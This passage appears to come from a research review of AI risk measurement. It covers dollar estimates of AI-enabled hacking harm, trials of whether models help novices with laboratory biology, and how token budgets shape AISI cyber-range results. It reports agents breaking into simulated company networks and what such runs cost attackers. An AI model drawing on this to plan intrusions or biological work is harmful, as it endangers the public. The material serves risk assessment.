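Only a few of the numbers behind the $67.9 billion come from measurements:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Annual harm without AI | $500 billion | Estimate from surveys and security spending |
| Success on the cyber range | 6 in 10 | Measured |
| Using that rate for real attacks on large companies | 60% | Assumption |
| Division among types of attack | Ten types | Assumption, fitted to the total |
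| Extra attempts because of AI | 2% to 20% | Assumption |
| Success rates of other added attempts | 0.1% to 30% | Assumption |
| Exposure under each form of release | 0 to 2 | Assumption |
| Effect of defensive AI | None | Assumption |

Sampling error in the measured success rate matters less than the other uncertainties. Varying the success rate across its 95% interval moves the total between about $58 billion and $76 billion, while varying annual harm without AI across its range moves the total between $13.6 billion and $135.8 billion.

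Applying results from the cyber range to real companies is a bigger problem. Anterola and colleagues also estimated the AT3 success rate by multiplying figures for each stage, borrowed from the ransomware scenario, and got 8.4% instead of 60%. They present this sevenfold gap as an open question. Using the lower figure would cut the AT3 contribution from $18 billion to about $2.5 billion. They give only single figures and have left the simulation that would turn these into ranges for later work.

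### Why biology has no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, with casualties in place of dollars, but don't put in values. In hacking, they can compare at least some inputs with surveys, incident records and cyber ranges. In biology, the number of sophisticated attacks in modern times is close to zero, no one has observed the success rate for a complete attack, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts could estimate all three, but there would be no attacks to check their estimates against.

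No validated test yet covers the whole path to a biological attack. Models do very well on questions about planning, but there are few accepted tests for the physical stages or for those that require tacit knowledge.

Their model has six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and they argue that big gains in the stages that depend on information may hardly change the risk while the physical stages remain difficult. This is true of the absolute risk but not of the relative risk. If an AI model raises the chance of completing the planning stage from 40% to 80%, and the chance of completing everything after it is 1 in 100,000, the overall chance rises from 4 in a million to 8 in a million. That is still tiny, but it has doubled, and so has the expected harm, which could matter if the number of casualties would be very large.

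The argument works better for future models. Once planning is nearly certain to succeed, better planning can add almost nothing, so any large increase in risk must come from the harder stages. Anterola and colleagues would therefore base a future biology threshold on experts' estimates for those stages, which no one has yet collected in a standard form. They warn that laboratory automation and AI design tools may already be making the physical stages easier. Attackers may also have more than one way to complete some stages, so multiplying together one probability of success per stage could understate the risk.

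Other researchers have produced conditional estimates. Righetti (2025), as described in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, assumes that AI has enabled a given share of science students to make a dangerous pathogen and estimates how much more likely an epidemic would become. Such an estimate can help a government prepare, but it doesn't show whether any AI model has given students that ability.

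### False precision and hidden assumptions

Critics object that a dollar figure looks more certain than it is. The $67.9 billion total has three significant digits, but one of its inputs is uncertain by a factor of ten and most of the others are guesses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns against "premature closure around simplified risk scores", since one risk may involve many interacting scenarios. Jackson and colleagues doubt that methods from nuclear power carry over easily to AI, because engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, while a general-purpose model can be put to uses no one has listed. A company could also choose assumptions that produce the result it wants. For a release limited to vetted customers, a modest change to the exposure factors decides whether it passes or fails.

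Supporters reply that yes-or-no thresholds depend on the same assumptions without stating them. Suppose safeguards cost $50 million a year and prevent half of the harm a model would add. They are worth it only if the model would add more than $100 million of harm a year. A developer who introduces them only when a model first completes a test attack is acting as if the added harm passes $100 million a year at about that point. Because the developer hasn't stated that figure, someone who disagrees can't dispute it. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they differ.

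Numerical forecasts are also easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* points out that a forecast of "significantly" more harm is hard to refute, whereas a forecast of ten times more harm would look wrong if losses stayed flat. Checking such forecasts against real-world losses is difficult in practice, because models, defences and criminals' habits all change at once. The paper therefore suggests that modellers register predictions before uplift trials, whose results arrive sooner and have clearer causes.

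The reply shows that yes-or-no thresholds contain guesses, but making those guesses explicit doesn't make them accurate. An estimate of expected harm is most trustworthy when its conclusion holds under any reasonable change to the inputs. In the hacking estimate, the finding that public access adds far more harm than internal use meets this standard, but the finding that vetting customers makes a release acceptable does not. Anterola and colleagues seem to agree, since they say their proposed floor at the first success would hold even if the dollar figures changed.

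Companies may have to estimate expected harm before the methods are ready. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of the most advanced models to use "state of the art" risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop with 22 experts, report no consensus on what counts as state of the art.

The estimates can at least show what to measure first. In the hacking model, doubling every assumed increase in attempts doubles the added harm, from $67.9 billion to $135.8 billion. No data support these increases, even though cheaper attacks are expected to do most of their damage by raising the number of attempts.

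## Do test scores predict what novices achieve in biology?

AI models overtook most human experts on written biology tests in early 2025. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 beat 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If such scores predict what people can do with a model, novices with o3 should manage laboratory work that novices with a search engine can't. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this on 153 novices in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* and found no clear difference between the two groups in how many finished the work.

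### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Active Site, a non-profit that measures what AI can do in biology, recruited people with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI, and Active Site then assigned them at random to two groups. The 76 people in one group could use the internet, including textbooks and YouTube, but no AI. The 77 in the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

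Participants then worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a goal for each of five tasks, but no instructions. The tasks were measuring very small volumes of liquid (pipetting), keeping human cells alive over several generations (cell culture), joining pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. Participants could retry each task as often as they liked, and the scientists who graded the results didn't know which group each result came from.

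Cell culture, cloning and virus production together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong and colleagues decided in advance that the main result would be the share of people who completed all three. These are the completion rates, most of them from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*:

| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio | 95% interval for the ratio |
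|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 | 0.89 to 1.25 |
| Cell culture | 55% | 69% | 1.25 | 0.97 to 1.62 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 | 0.42 to 1.69 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 | 0.72 to 3.29 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 | 0.57 to 4.43 |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 |

The last row represents five people out of 76 and four out of 77, so one or two lucky participants could have reversed it.

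None of these differences is statistically significant. Cell culture came closest, and the gap was significant among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, at 80% with AI and 63% without. That evidence is weaker because it leaves out people who dropped out after the random assignment, and because with four separate tasks to test, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about one time in ten. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner on average.

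People with AI tended to get further, even when they didn't finish. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI succeeded. They estimate an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. The results for the 21 steps aren't independent, though, because someone who is ahead at an early step will usually still be ahead at a later one.

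To get a more precise estimate, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model after the trial. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true ratio is above 1. This suggests that the AI models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little.

### Effects the trial could not exclude

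Hong and colleagues assumed when planning the trial that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it. About 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. The success rates they observed were much lower, and at those rates the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a rise to 17%.

The 95% interval for the difference in core completion runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points. AI could therefore have helped up to seven more people in every hundred finish, doubling the success rate, without the trial reliably detecting it. The intervals for single tasks include larger gains, of up to 28 points in cell culture and 18 points in virus production. The trial was not an equivalence test, so it does not prove that the models made no difference.

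Before the results came out, subject experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records) predicted that 12% of novices would finish without AI and 27% with it. The trial ruled out that gain of 15 percentage points, which lies well outside the interval, but it did not rule out the predicted ratio of 2.25. The forecasters had expected unaided novices to do better than they did.

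The trial was easier than an attacker's work in some ways and harder in others. Participants didn't have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or combine the tasks into one project, and the cloning task was simpler than cloning usually is. But they could work only during sessions, couldn't ask anyone for help and had to stop after eight weeks. METR, whose account comes from a researcher on the trial, concludes that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect of AI in the real world.

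### Larger gains on written tasks

AI helped novices far more with tasks done entirely on a computer than it did in the laboratory trial. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave biology novices questions and programming problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered questions over two months, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. The models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, much the same generation as those in the laboratory trial.

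Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI outscored experts on three of the four benchmarks that had expert results. The experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison somewhat favors the novices. The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so users sometimes made the results worse.

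A fourfold improvement can still leave performance quite poor. *Novice Uplift?* (2026), a critical commentary on the study, puts accuracy at 5% without AI and 17% with it, so most answers were still wrong. Allowing for rounding, the headline figure of 4.16 is too high to be the ratio of those rates but may be their odds ratio.

Odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. If *p* is the probability of success, the odds are

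odds = p / (1 − p)

A success rate of 20% means odds of 0.25 (0.2 ÷ 0.8), and a rate of 50% means odds of 1. An odds ratio divides one group's odds by the other's. It is close to the ratio of the two groups' success rates when success is rare and much larger when success is common.

This matters for the most striking result on written protocols, which are step-by-step instructions for an experiment. AISI asked people without expertise to write protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a leading AI model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one compared with those who had only the internet, with an interval from 2.8 to 7.9. AISI published the odds ratio without the two success rates behind it, and the same ratio could describe very different changes:

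| Success rate without AI | Odds without AI | Odds with AI | Success rate with AI | Ratio of the success rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.05 | 4.5% | 4.5 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 1.18 | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 1 | 4.7 | 82% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 18.8 | 95% | 1.2 |

A reader who takes the result to mean "4.7 times as likely" will overstate it in every row, and badly in the last two.

The laboratory results look smaller than AISI's even on the same scale. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the odds ratio was about 1.8 for cell culture and 1.7 for virus production. The tasks and participants differed, so the exact size of the gap is not very meaningful, but the lower end of AISI's interval is well above both figures.

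### Why a better plan may not mean a finished experiment

Part of the explanation is that a laboratory study could miss a large gain in written planning. A novice needs a workable plan and then has to carry it out. Suppose AI raises the share of people with a workable plan from 20% to 54%, as in the second row of the table, and 12% of people with such a plan succeed at the bench. The share who finish then rises from 2.4% to 6.5%. That is the same 2.7-fold increase as on paper, but it is a gain of only four percentage points, and researchers would need about 400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

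People without AI also have more chances to catch up in a laboratory than in a written test. Someone writing a protocol gets no sign that a step is wrong, while someone in a laboratory for eight weeks can watch cells die and try again. Participants without AI could also watch videos, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Videos can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in writing.

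A good written answer may not be enough to carry out an experiment. AISI's graders score protocols from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means the protocol lacks something essential. AISI checked some of the protocols in a real laboratory, which makes its grades more believable than most. But a protocol can contain every essential element and still leave a beginner to work out many details, and a mistake in any of them can ruin the result.

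Beginners may also struggle to get useful help from a model. They can't always tell a wrong answer from a right one, and they may not know what to ask next. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a picture is often the easiest way to explain a failed experiment. Between the second week and the eighth, the AI group came to see the models as less helpful, while people without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them.

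It isn't clear whether using the models more would have solved this. Hong and colleagues found no significant link between how heavily people used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, though their interval is wide enough to include a substantial one. AISI, however, reports that in its own unpublished laboratory studies, novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. It gives no figures, and persistent people probably both ask more questions and do better experiments, which could explain the link.

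Experienced scientists seem to face a similar gap, so inexperience can't be the whole explanation. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (2026) describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

### Which models the trials tested

The earliest studies are now only of historical interest. In early 2024, the RAND Corporation and OpenAI each asked people to plan biological attacks on paper, with or without the AI models of the time. OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Neither study found a statistically significant benefit from using the models. In 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* reported on ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory with no laboratory experience, some of whom could use OpenAI's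 o1. The results leaned towards a benefit from o1, but ten people were too few to establish one.

Companies have since run larger trials, mostly with trained biologists. In a late 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4.5, biologists with doctorates wrote plans for reconstructing a virus, and those using the model scored 1.97 times as high as those with only the internet. In a 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates earned about 64% of the available points with the model and 37% without it. The difference was significant, but graders judged none of the plans fully workable. The 16-hour exercise that Anthropic used in its threshold decision on Mythos 5.2 also ended with written work.

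| Trial | Participants | Work | Models | Age of the models in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 10 novices | Laboratory | o1 | About 2 years |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Laboratory | o3, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4; GPT-5 for the last two weeks | About 18 months |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Computer | o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4 | About 18 months |
| AISI | Non-experts | Written protocols | Not named, 2025 or earlier | At least a year |
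| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Biologists with doctorates | Written plans | Claude Mythos Preview | 8 months |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 | Teams | Written research | Claude Mythos 5.2 | 1 month |

The laboratory evidence covers only older models, so the evidence on newer ones comes from written work. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result to estimate the worst that leading models could do. METR reports that companies released four new leading models during the trial alone. GPT-6 Astra is several generations newer than o3, and no one has shown how novices using it would perform in a laboratory.

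### The dispute over tacit knowledge

People who expect laboratory work to remain a barrier usually point to tacit knowledge, or practical know-how. Besides the trial's lack of a clear result, they can cite its high failure rate. About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, with or without AI, after as many as 156 hours in a laboratory equipped for them. A lone attacker would also have to obtain the materials, connect the stages and work with something much more dangerous than a harmless virus. On this view, models that score higher on tests remove a lesser obstacle.

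*How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), however, reports a survey of more than 100 national security experts in which 70% believed that AI meaningfully raises the risk of a biological weapon or will within two to three years. They saw the main danger as AI making attacks easier for less skilled people. A survey of opinion can't settle the question, because forecasters expected much larger gains than the trial found.

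SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, published a more detailed argument in October 2026. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, and their colleagues object that people use one term for skills that differ enormously in difficulty. They arrange the skills by how long a person needs to acquire them:

| Skill | Time to acquire |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques | Days with supervision, weeks without |
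| Following a procedure in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a procedure to local conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that nobody has documented | Years |

Jia and colleagues accept that the skills at the bottom are real barriers for a novice, but they claim that the simplest route to misuse needs only the ones at the top. They conclude that biosecurity professionals rely too much on attackers' inexperience. They point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, that 7,500 students a year enter an international competition in engineering living things, and that amateurs have built laboratories at home. They add that training material is easy to find and that many procedures tolerate mistakes.

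The number of students who learn laboratory work shows that ordinary people can do so. It is weaker evidence about someone learning alone, because students have teachers, classmates and a working laboratory. The argument also depends mostly on the claim about the simplest route, which no safe experiment can test directly.

The trial still supports part of SecureBio's case. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for beginners, because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% managed it without AI or a teacher. Pipetting, the most purely manual task, had the highest success rate. Success was much rarer in cloning, where participants first had to work out on a computer which pieces of DNA to use. This pattern suggests that poor manual skill was not the main problem.

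*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and a colleague, 2026), a joint analysis by SecureBio and RAND, examined that step using the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. Many of the 56 people who had asked for the right materials for cloning had also asked for wrong ones, and then used them. The original results counted 12 successes among all 56, a rate of 21%, which suggested that most had failed at the lab work. But only 29 people started their last attempt with a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, and the 12 successes are 41% of that smaller group.

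Many of these mistakes came from the models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice on the computer-based part of the task, especially when a question was badly worded, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same errors. If all 60 people who started the task had begun with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed cloning, compared with the 18% who did so without AI.

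The 41% estimate is an upper bound, because people who chose the right materials were probably also more careful at the bench. Its 95% interval runs from about 24% to 61%. Even at 41%, most people given a sound plan would have failed. The reanalysis therefore attributes some of the failures to the models' advice rather than the novices' lab skills, but it doesn't show that those skills didn't matter.

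Newer models still make planning mistakes on harder problems. The benchmark *BenchBench-Cloning* (October 2026) includes 50 tasks that ask for a complete cloning plan. GPT-6 Astra passed 27% of them, and it had still not solved 14 after ten attempts at each. Most failures involved checks that an experienced biologist makes routinely, and few came from missing knowledge. *BenchBench-Cloning* concludes that an expert still has to review the plans. These results are consistent with SecureBio's finding that newer models avoid the old mistakes, because the trial's cloning task was simplified.

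A model's ten attempts at a plan help only someone who can tell which one works, so the same model may save an expert weeks but give a novice ten plausible plans that they can't judge. The knowledge barrier adds to the physical one, because a person who can't judge a plan loses time in the lab testing plans that fail.

Automation could also reduce the need for hand skill. In *ABC-Bench*, another 2026 study, researchers had a model write the instructions for a laboratory robot that joins pieces of DNA, and the robot succeeded in all three runs. People returned the error messages to the model until the instructions worked. Three successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, and the robot handled only one procedure, which was harmless. An attacker would still need money to buy a robot and somewhere to put it, so the barrier would shift from skill towards money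 and access.

Better tests may narrow the gap between scores and practice. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data. OpenAI says it built them because older benchmarks use charts and images chosen for scientific papers, which may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. A model that interprets messy results well should be more useful to a beginner than one that can only answer textbook questions, but this too needs to be tested in a trial with people.

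SecureBio and its opponents both expect a novice to acquire manual skills with practice and to struggle with failures that nobody has written down. They disagree about how much skill at solving such problems an attack requires, and how much of that skill a model can supply. Time matters as much as talent. SecureBio estimates that eight weeks alone in a laboratory is about enough to learn the basic techniques and barely enough to learn a whole procedure, which is close to what the trial found. An attacker prepared to spend a year might do much better, with or without AI.

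### A trial that would settle the question

To find out whether test scores predict how much AI helps novices, researchers need at least three groups doing the same tasks: one with the internet alone, one with a model from mid-2025, and one with a current model that scores much higher on written tests. They should use the same outcome, completion of all three core tasks, and record whether the advice each person received was correct. Repeating the trial with only an internet group and one current model would show whether AI now helps novices, but not whether test scores predict how much.

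METR gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of a result that would change the overall assessment. With a starting rate of 6.6%, a trial would need about 133 people per group for a 95% chance of detecting that gain. Showing that a model adds less than 10 points would take about 160 people per group if the true gain were zero. A trial with 480 people could therefore be large enough for both tests. A gain of five points would still be open to dispute, because it would nearly double the success rate but be too small to detect reliably.

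The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million, less than METR's estimate of $2.9 million for the written benchmark LAB-Bench, and adding another model to a trial costs relatively little. METR considers skilled organisers harder to find than money, since the first trial occupied four people for more than a year. It recommends running a new trial about every six months and pilot studies with expert teams, whose success is harder to define.

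Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters thought a fivefold gain in a repeat trial would go with a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A fivefold gain from 6.6% would mean that a third of novices completed the core tasks. Given the results of the trial by Hong and colleagues, a gain of that size is very unlikely for the models of mid-2025.

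If the current model raised completion by 15 points or more and the older one didn't, higher test scores would have translated into lower skill requirements in the lab, and bad advice would be the best explanation for the weak result in 2025. If participants received correct advice from the current model but the 90% interval for its effect still lay within 10 points of zero, hands-on skill would be the barrier, and a developer could not infer from a high test score that novices had become much more capable.

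## How much does the evaluation budget change the result?

A high score in biology can overstate what a novice will achieve with a model, but in hacking, where an agent can do most of the work by itself, a low score may only mean that the evaluator stopped the agent too soon. Every agent test has a cut-off, usually a token budget. If models that fail at one budget succeed at a larger one, any claim about whether a model can do a task has to specify the budget.

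Until late 2025, the budget limit rarely affected the result. Agents lost track of their work or failed to recover from mistakes, so longer runs mostly just cost more. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published with Irregular in March 2026, reports that models released from November 2025 onwards could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators usually allowed.

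### More tokens, more successes

AISI and Irregular each ran older and newer models on a selection of their private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, or rounds of action. A model can't process 50 million tokens at once, so AISI gave its agents a tool that condensed the record of their earlier work.

AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, which means that each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points:

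success rate = a + b × log₂(tokens)

In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so *b*, the gain per doubling, is about 5.4 points. If the pattern continued, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens and 53% with ten times that. The line has to flatten eventually, because a success rate can't pass 100%.

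The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at 10 million would have recorded those tasks as beyond the models. Almost any attacker could afford the larger runs. With the 50-million limit, a run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's average cost per run ranged from under $1 on easier challenges to $20 on most hard ones, and was close to $100 on a few.

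Both organisations ran enough attempts to show that larger budgets help, but too few to measure success rates precisely. They also can't say exactly how much of the gain came from the software around the model. The model clearly matters, though, because newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones did with the same type of software.

### Why the cost of a success falls and then rises

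A larger budget raises the success rate and the cost of each failure. The expected cost per success (total spending divided by successes) therefore depends on where the evaluator stops each run. This invented example assumes that a million tokens cost $1 and that a run ends as soon as it succeeds:

| Token limit per run | Success rate | Average cost per run | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
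| 2 million | 1% | $2.00 | $200 |
| 5 million | 10% | $4.83 | $48 |
| 10 million | 20% | $9.08 | $45 |
| 20 million | 30% | $16.58 | $55 |
| 50 million | 35% | $36.83 | $105 |

With a very low token limit, the attacker pays for many runs that are cut off before they finish. Raising the limit lets more runs finish, which lowers the average cost per success. Eventually, most of the runs still going have made a fatal error or met a problem the model can't solve, and extending them wastes money. The average starts to rise when each additional success costs more than the current average. Going from 5 million to 10 million tokens costs an extra $4.25 per run and adds 10 percentage points to the success rate, or about $43 per additional success, which is below the average of $48. Going from 10 million to 20 million costs $75 per additional success, so the average rises.

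AISI and Irregular found curves of this shape on their difficult tasks. They suggest looking for the dip, because a figure calculated at any other limit overstates what a sensible attacker would pay. They also say the dip can give the best estimate of capability without overspending. That claim is more doubtful, because in the example an evaluator who stopped at the dip would report a success rate of 20%, although the same model can reach 35%.

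A limit of 10 million tokens per run is right for an attacker who can start again after each failure. Four such runs cost at most $40 and give a 59% chance of at least one success, while a single run of 50 million tokens costs up to $50 and gives a 35% chance. An attacker who has only one chance at a target would choose the longer run. Restarting also doesn't help when the task can't be finished within the shorter limit.

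### Long tasks run out of tokens first

AISI's *More compute, more capability* relates the tokens an agent needs to the time the same task would take a skilled person. For each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own hacking tasks, AISI took the successful run that used the fewest tokens, whichever model produced it. The results roughly follow a power law,

tokens needed = k × (human time)^α

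where *k* is a constant and α is about 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes a person twice as long therefore needs 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens, and one that takes ten times as long needs 5 to 10 times as many.

Suppose α is 1 and an hour of expert work takes 1.5 million tokens. A budget of 2.5 million tokens then covers tasks of up to 1 hour 40 minutes, 10 million covers nearly 7 hours, and 50 million covers about 33. At the smallest budget, a model capable of all these tasks would appear unable to do any that take longer than 1 hour 40 minutes. A fixed budget leaves enough tokens for short tasks but cuts off the longest ones, which in hacking tend to be the ones that worry governments most.

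Individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. The data also leave out tasks that no agent solved within its budget. Some of those were probably long tasks that needed many tokens, so the true relation may be steeper. AISI's rule of thumb is also steeper than its exponents imply. It puts an hour's work at millions of tokens and a week's at billions, an increase of roughly 1,000 times. If α is no more than 1, a 40-hour week should need at most 40 times as many tokens as an hour.

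### The Last Ones and its successor

The clearest case of a budget determining a result is The Last Ones (TLO), a 32-step AISI cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. Anterola and colleagues based their proposed hacking threshold on it. According to the news site The Decoder, the agent has to find weaknesses, steal credentials, and move through the network to a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

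No model that AISI had tested when it published its analysis of compute could complete TLO with less than 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, which would be generous for many benchmarks, every model would have scored zero. With AISI's standard limit of 100 million, several have succeeded:

- GPT-5.5 completed the range in 2 of 10 attempts when AISI first tested it. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, gives 3 of 10.
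- Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That was a newer version than the one AISI had first tested, although Anthropic had not changed the model's name.
- By July 2026, four publicly released models with private weights had completed it, the best of them in 7 of 10 attempts.
- Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). (CAISI is the American government's equivalent of AISI.)

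Kimi K3's single success matters because Moonshot planned to publish the model's weights within days of the test. The model reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the leading American models and step 11 for GLM-5.2, previously the best open-weight model at hacking. Kimi K3's one success would still be enough to meet the threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose, though the model almost certainly would not have met it with a limit of 20 million.

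TLO is easier than a real network in several ways. It has no defenders, doesn't penalize the agent for setting off alarms, and contains a route that AISI planted for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) introduces a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

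Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median success took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. With a spending limit of $150 per run, at least half of each model's successful runs would have failed. The five-hour run in the headline was the fastest of the twelve successes and cost about $50.

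Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives two reasons for caution. A set-up error gave the models more access than AISI had intended, so they began somewhat like an attacker who is already inside. AISI also accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

### How the budget changes a trend

Governments use time horizons to judge how fast AI hacking ability is growing. A time horizon is the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes an expert. AISI calculates its horizons at an 80% success rate and allows only 2.5 million tokens per task. It knows that this limit understates what models can do, but keeping it constant makes models from different years comparable. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon for them.

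In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon under the low limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from the 8 months it had estimated three months earlier. The newer estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months if any single model is left out, and METR's data on software tasks give a similar doubling time of 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted.

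Raising the limit to 50 million tokens changes both the horizon and the trend:

| | 2.5 million tokens | 50 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon of the best models | About 2 hours | About 14 hours |
| Horizon of another recent model | About 40 minutes | About 4 hours |
| Slope of the trend over the past year | Baseline | About 60% steeper |

A slope 60% steeper means that the horizon doubles in 62% of the time. Purely as an illustration, this would shorten the estimated doubling time from 4.7 months to 2.9 months, and the horizon would grow about 17-fold in a year instead of 6-fold. The trend is steeper at a higher token limit because newer models gain more from extra tokens than older ones do.

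The 14-hour figure is rough. In May the longest task in AISI's collection took 12 hours, only six tasks took 8 hours or more, and few experts had been timed on those six, so the tasks can't be used to check a 14-hour horizon directly. The direction of the change is much more certain than its size. GPT-5.5, for example, solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the low limit, and all six on every attempt once AISI removed the limit.

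The token budget rose 20-fold, but the horizon grew only six- or sevenfold. If tokens alone set the horizon, the power law would predict at least 20-fold growth, so something else also limits the models. The power law describes the success that used the fewest tokens on each task, while the horizon requires a model to succeed four times out of five, and a bigger budget doesn't fix every kind of unreliability.

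Both trends are correct, but the one at 50 million tokens describes attackers better, because hardly any attacker would give up after spending the $2 or so that 2.5 million tokens cost. That figure is based on AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), which puts the price of 100 million tokens in a cyber range at about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. At the same rate, 50 million tokens cost about $43.

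A test with a low token limit may rank models correctly even when it badly understates what they can do. In the same study, AISI concluded that models with published weights were four to seven months behind private models, after matching them to older private models of similar ability. The matches stayed the same when AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens.

### Where extra spending stops helping

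A larger token budget doesn't raise success on every kind of task. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks that don't involve hacking. They ran each task five times telling the model after every submission whether its answer was right, and five times telling it only that the answer had been saved. In both conditions, the model could keep submitting until it ran out of tokens or began to repeat itself.

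They measured the gain from going beyond the budget that published evaluations typically use. They also calculated what would happen if the model divided the largest budget among ten separate attempts instead of spending it on one long one. Gains are in percentage points, averaged over the models:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget (tokens) | Gain from the larger budget | Further gain from splitting it into ten |
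|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench (software) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 2.8 |
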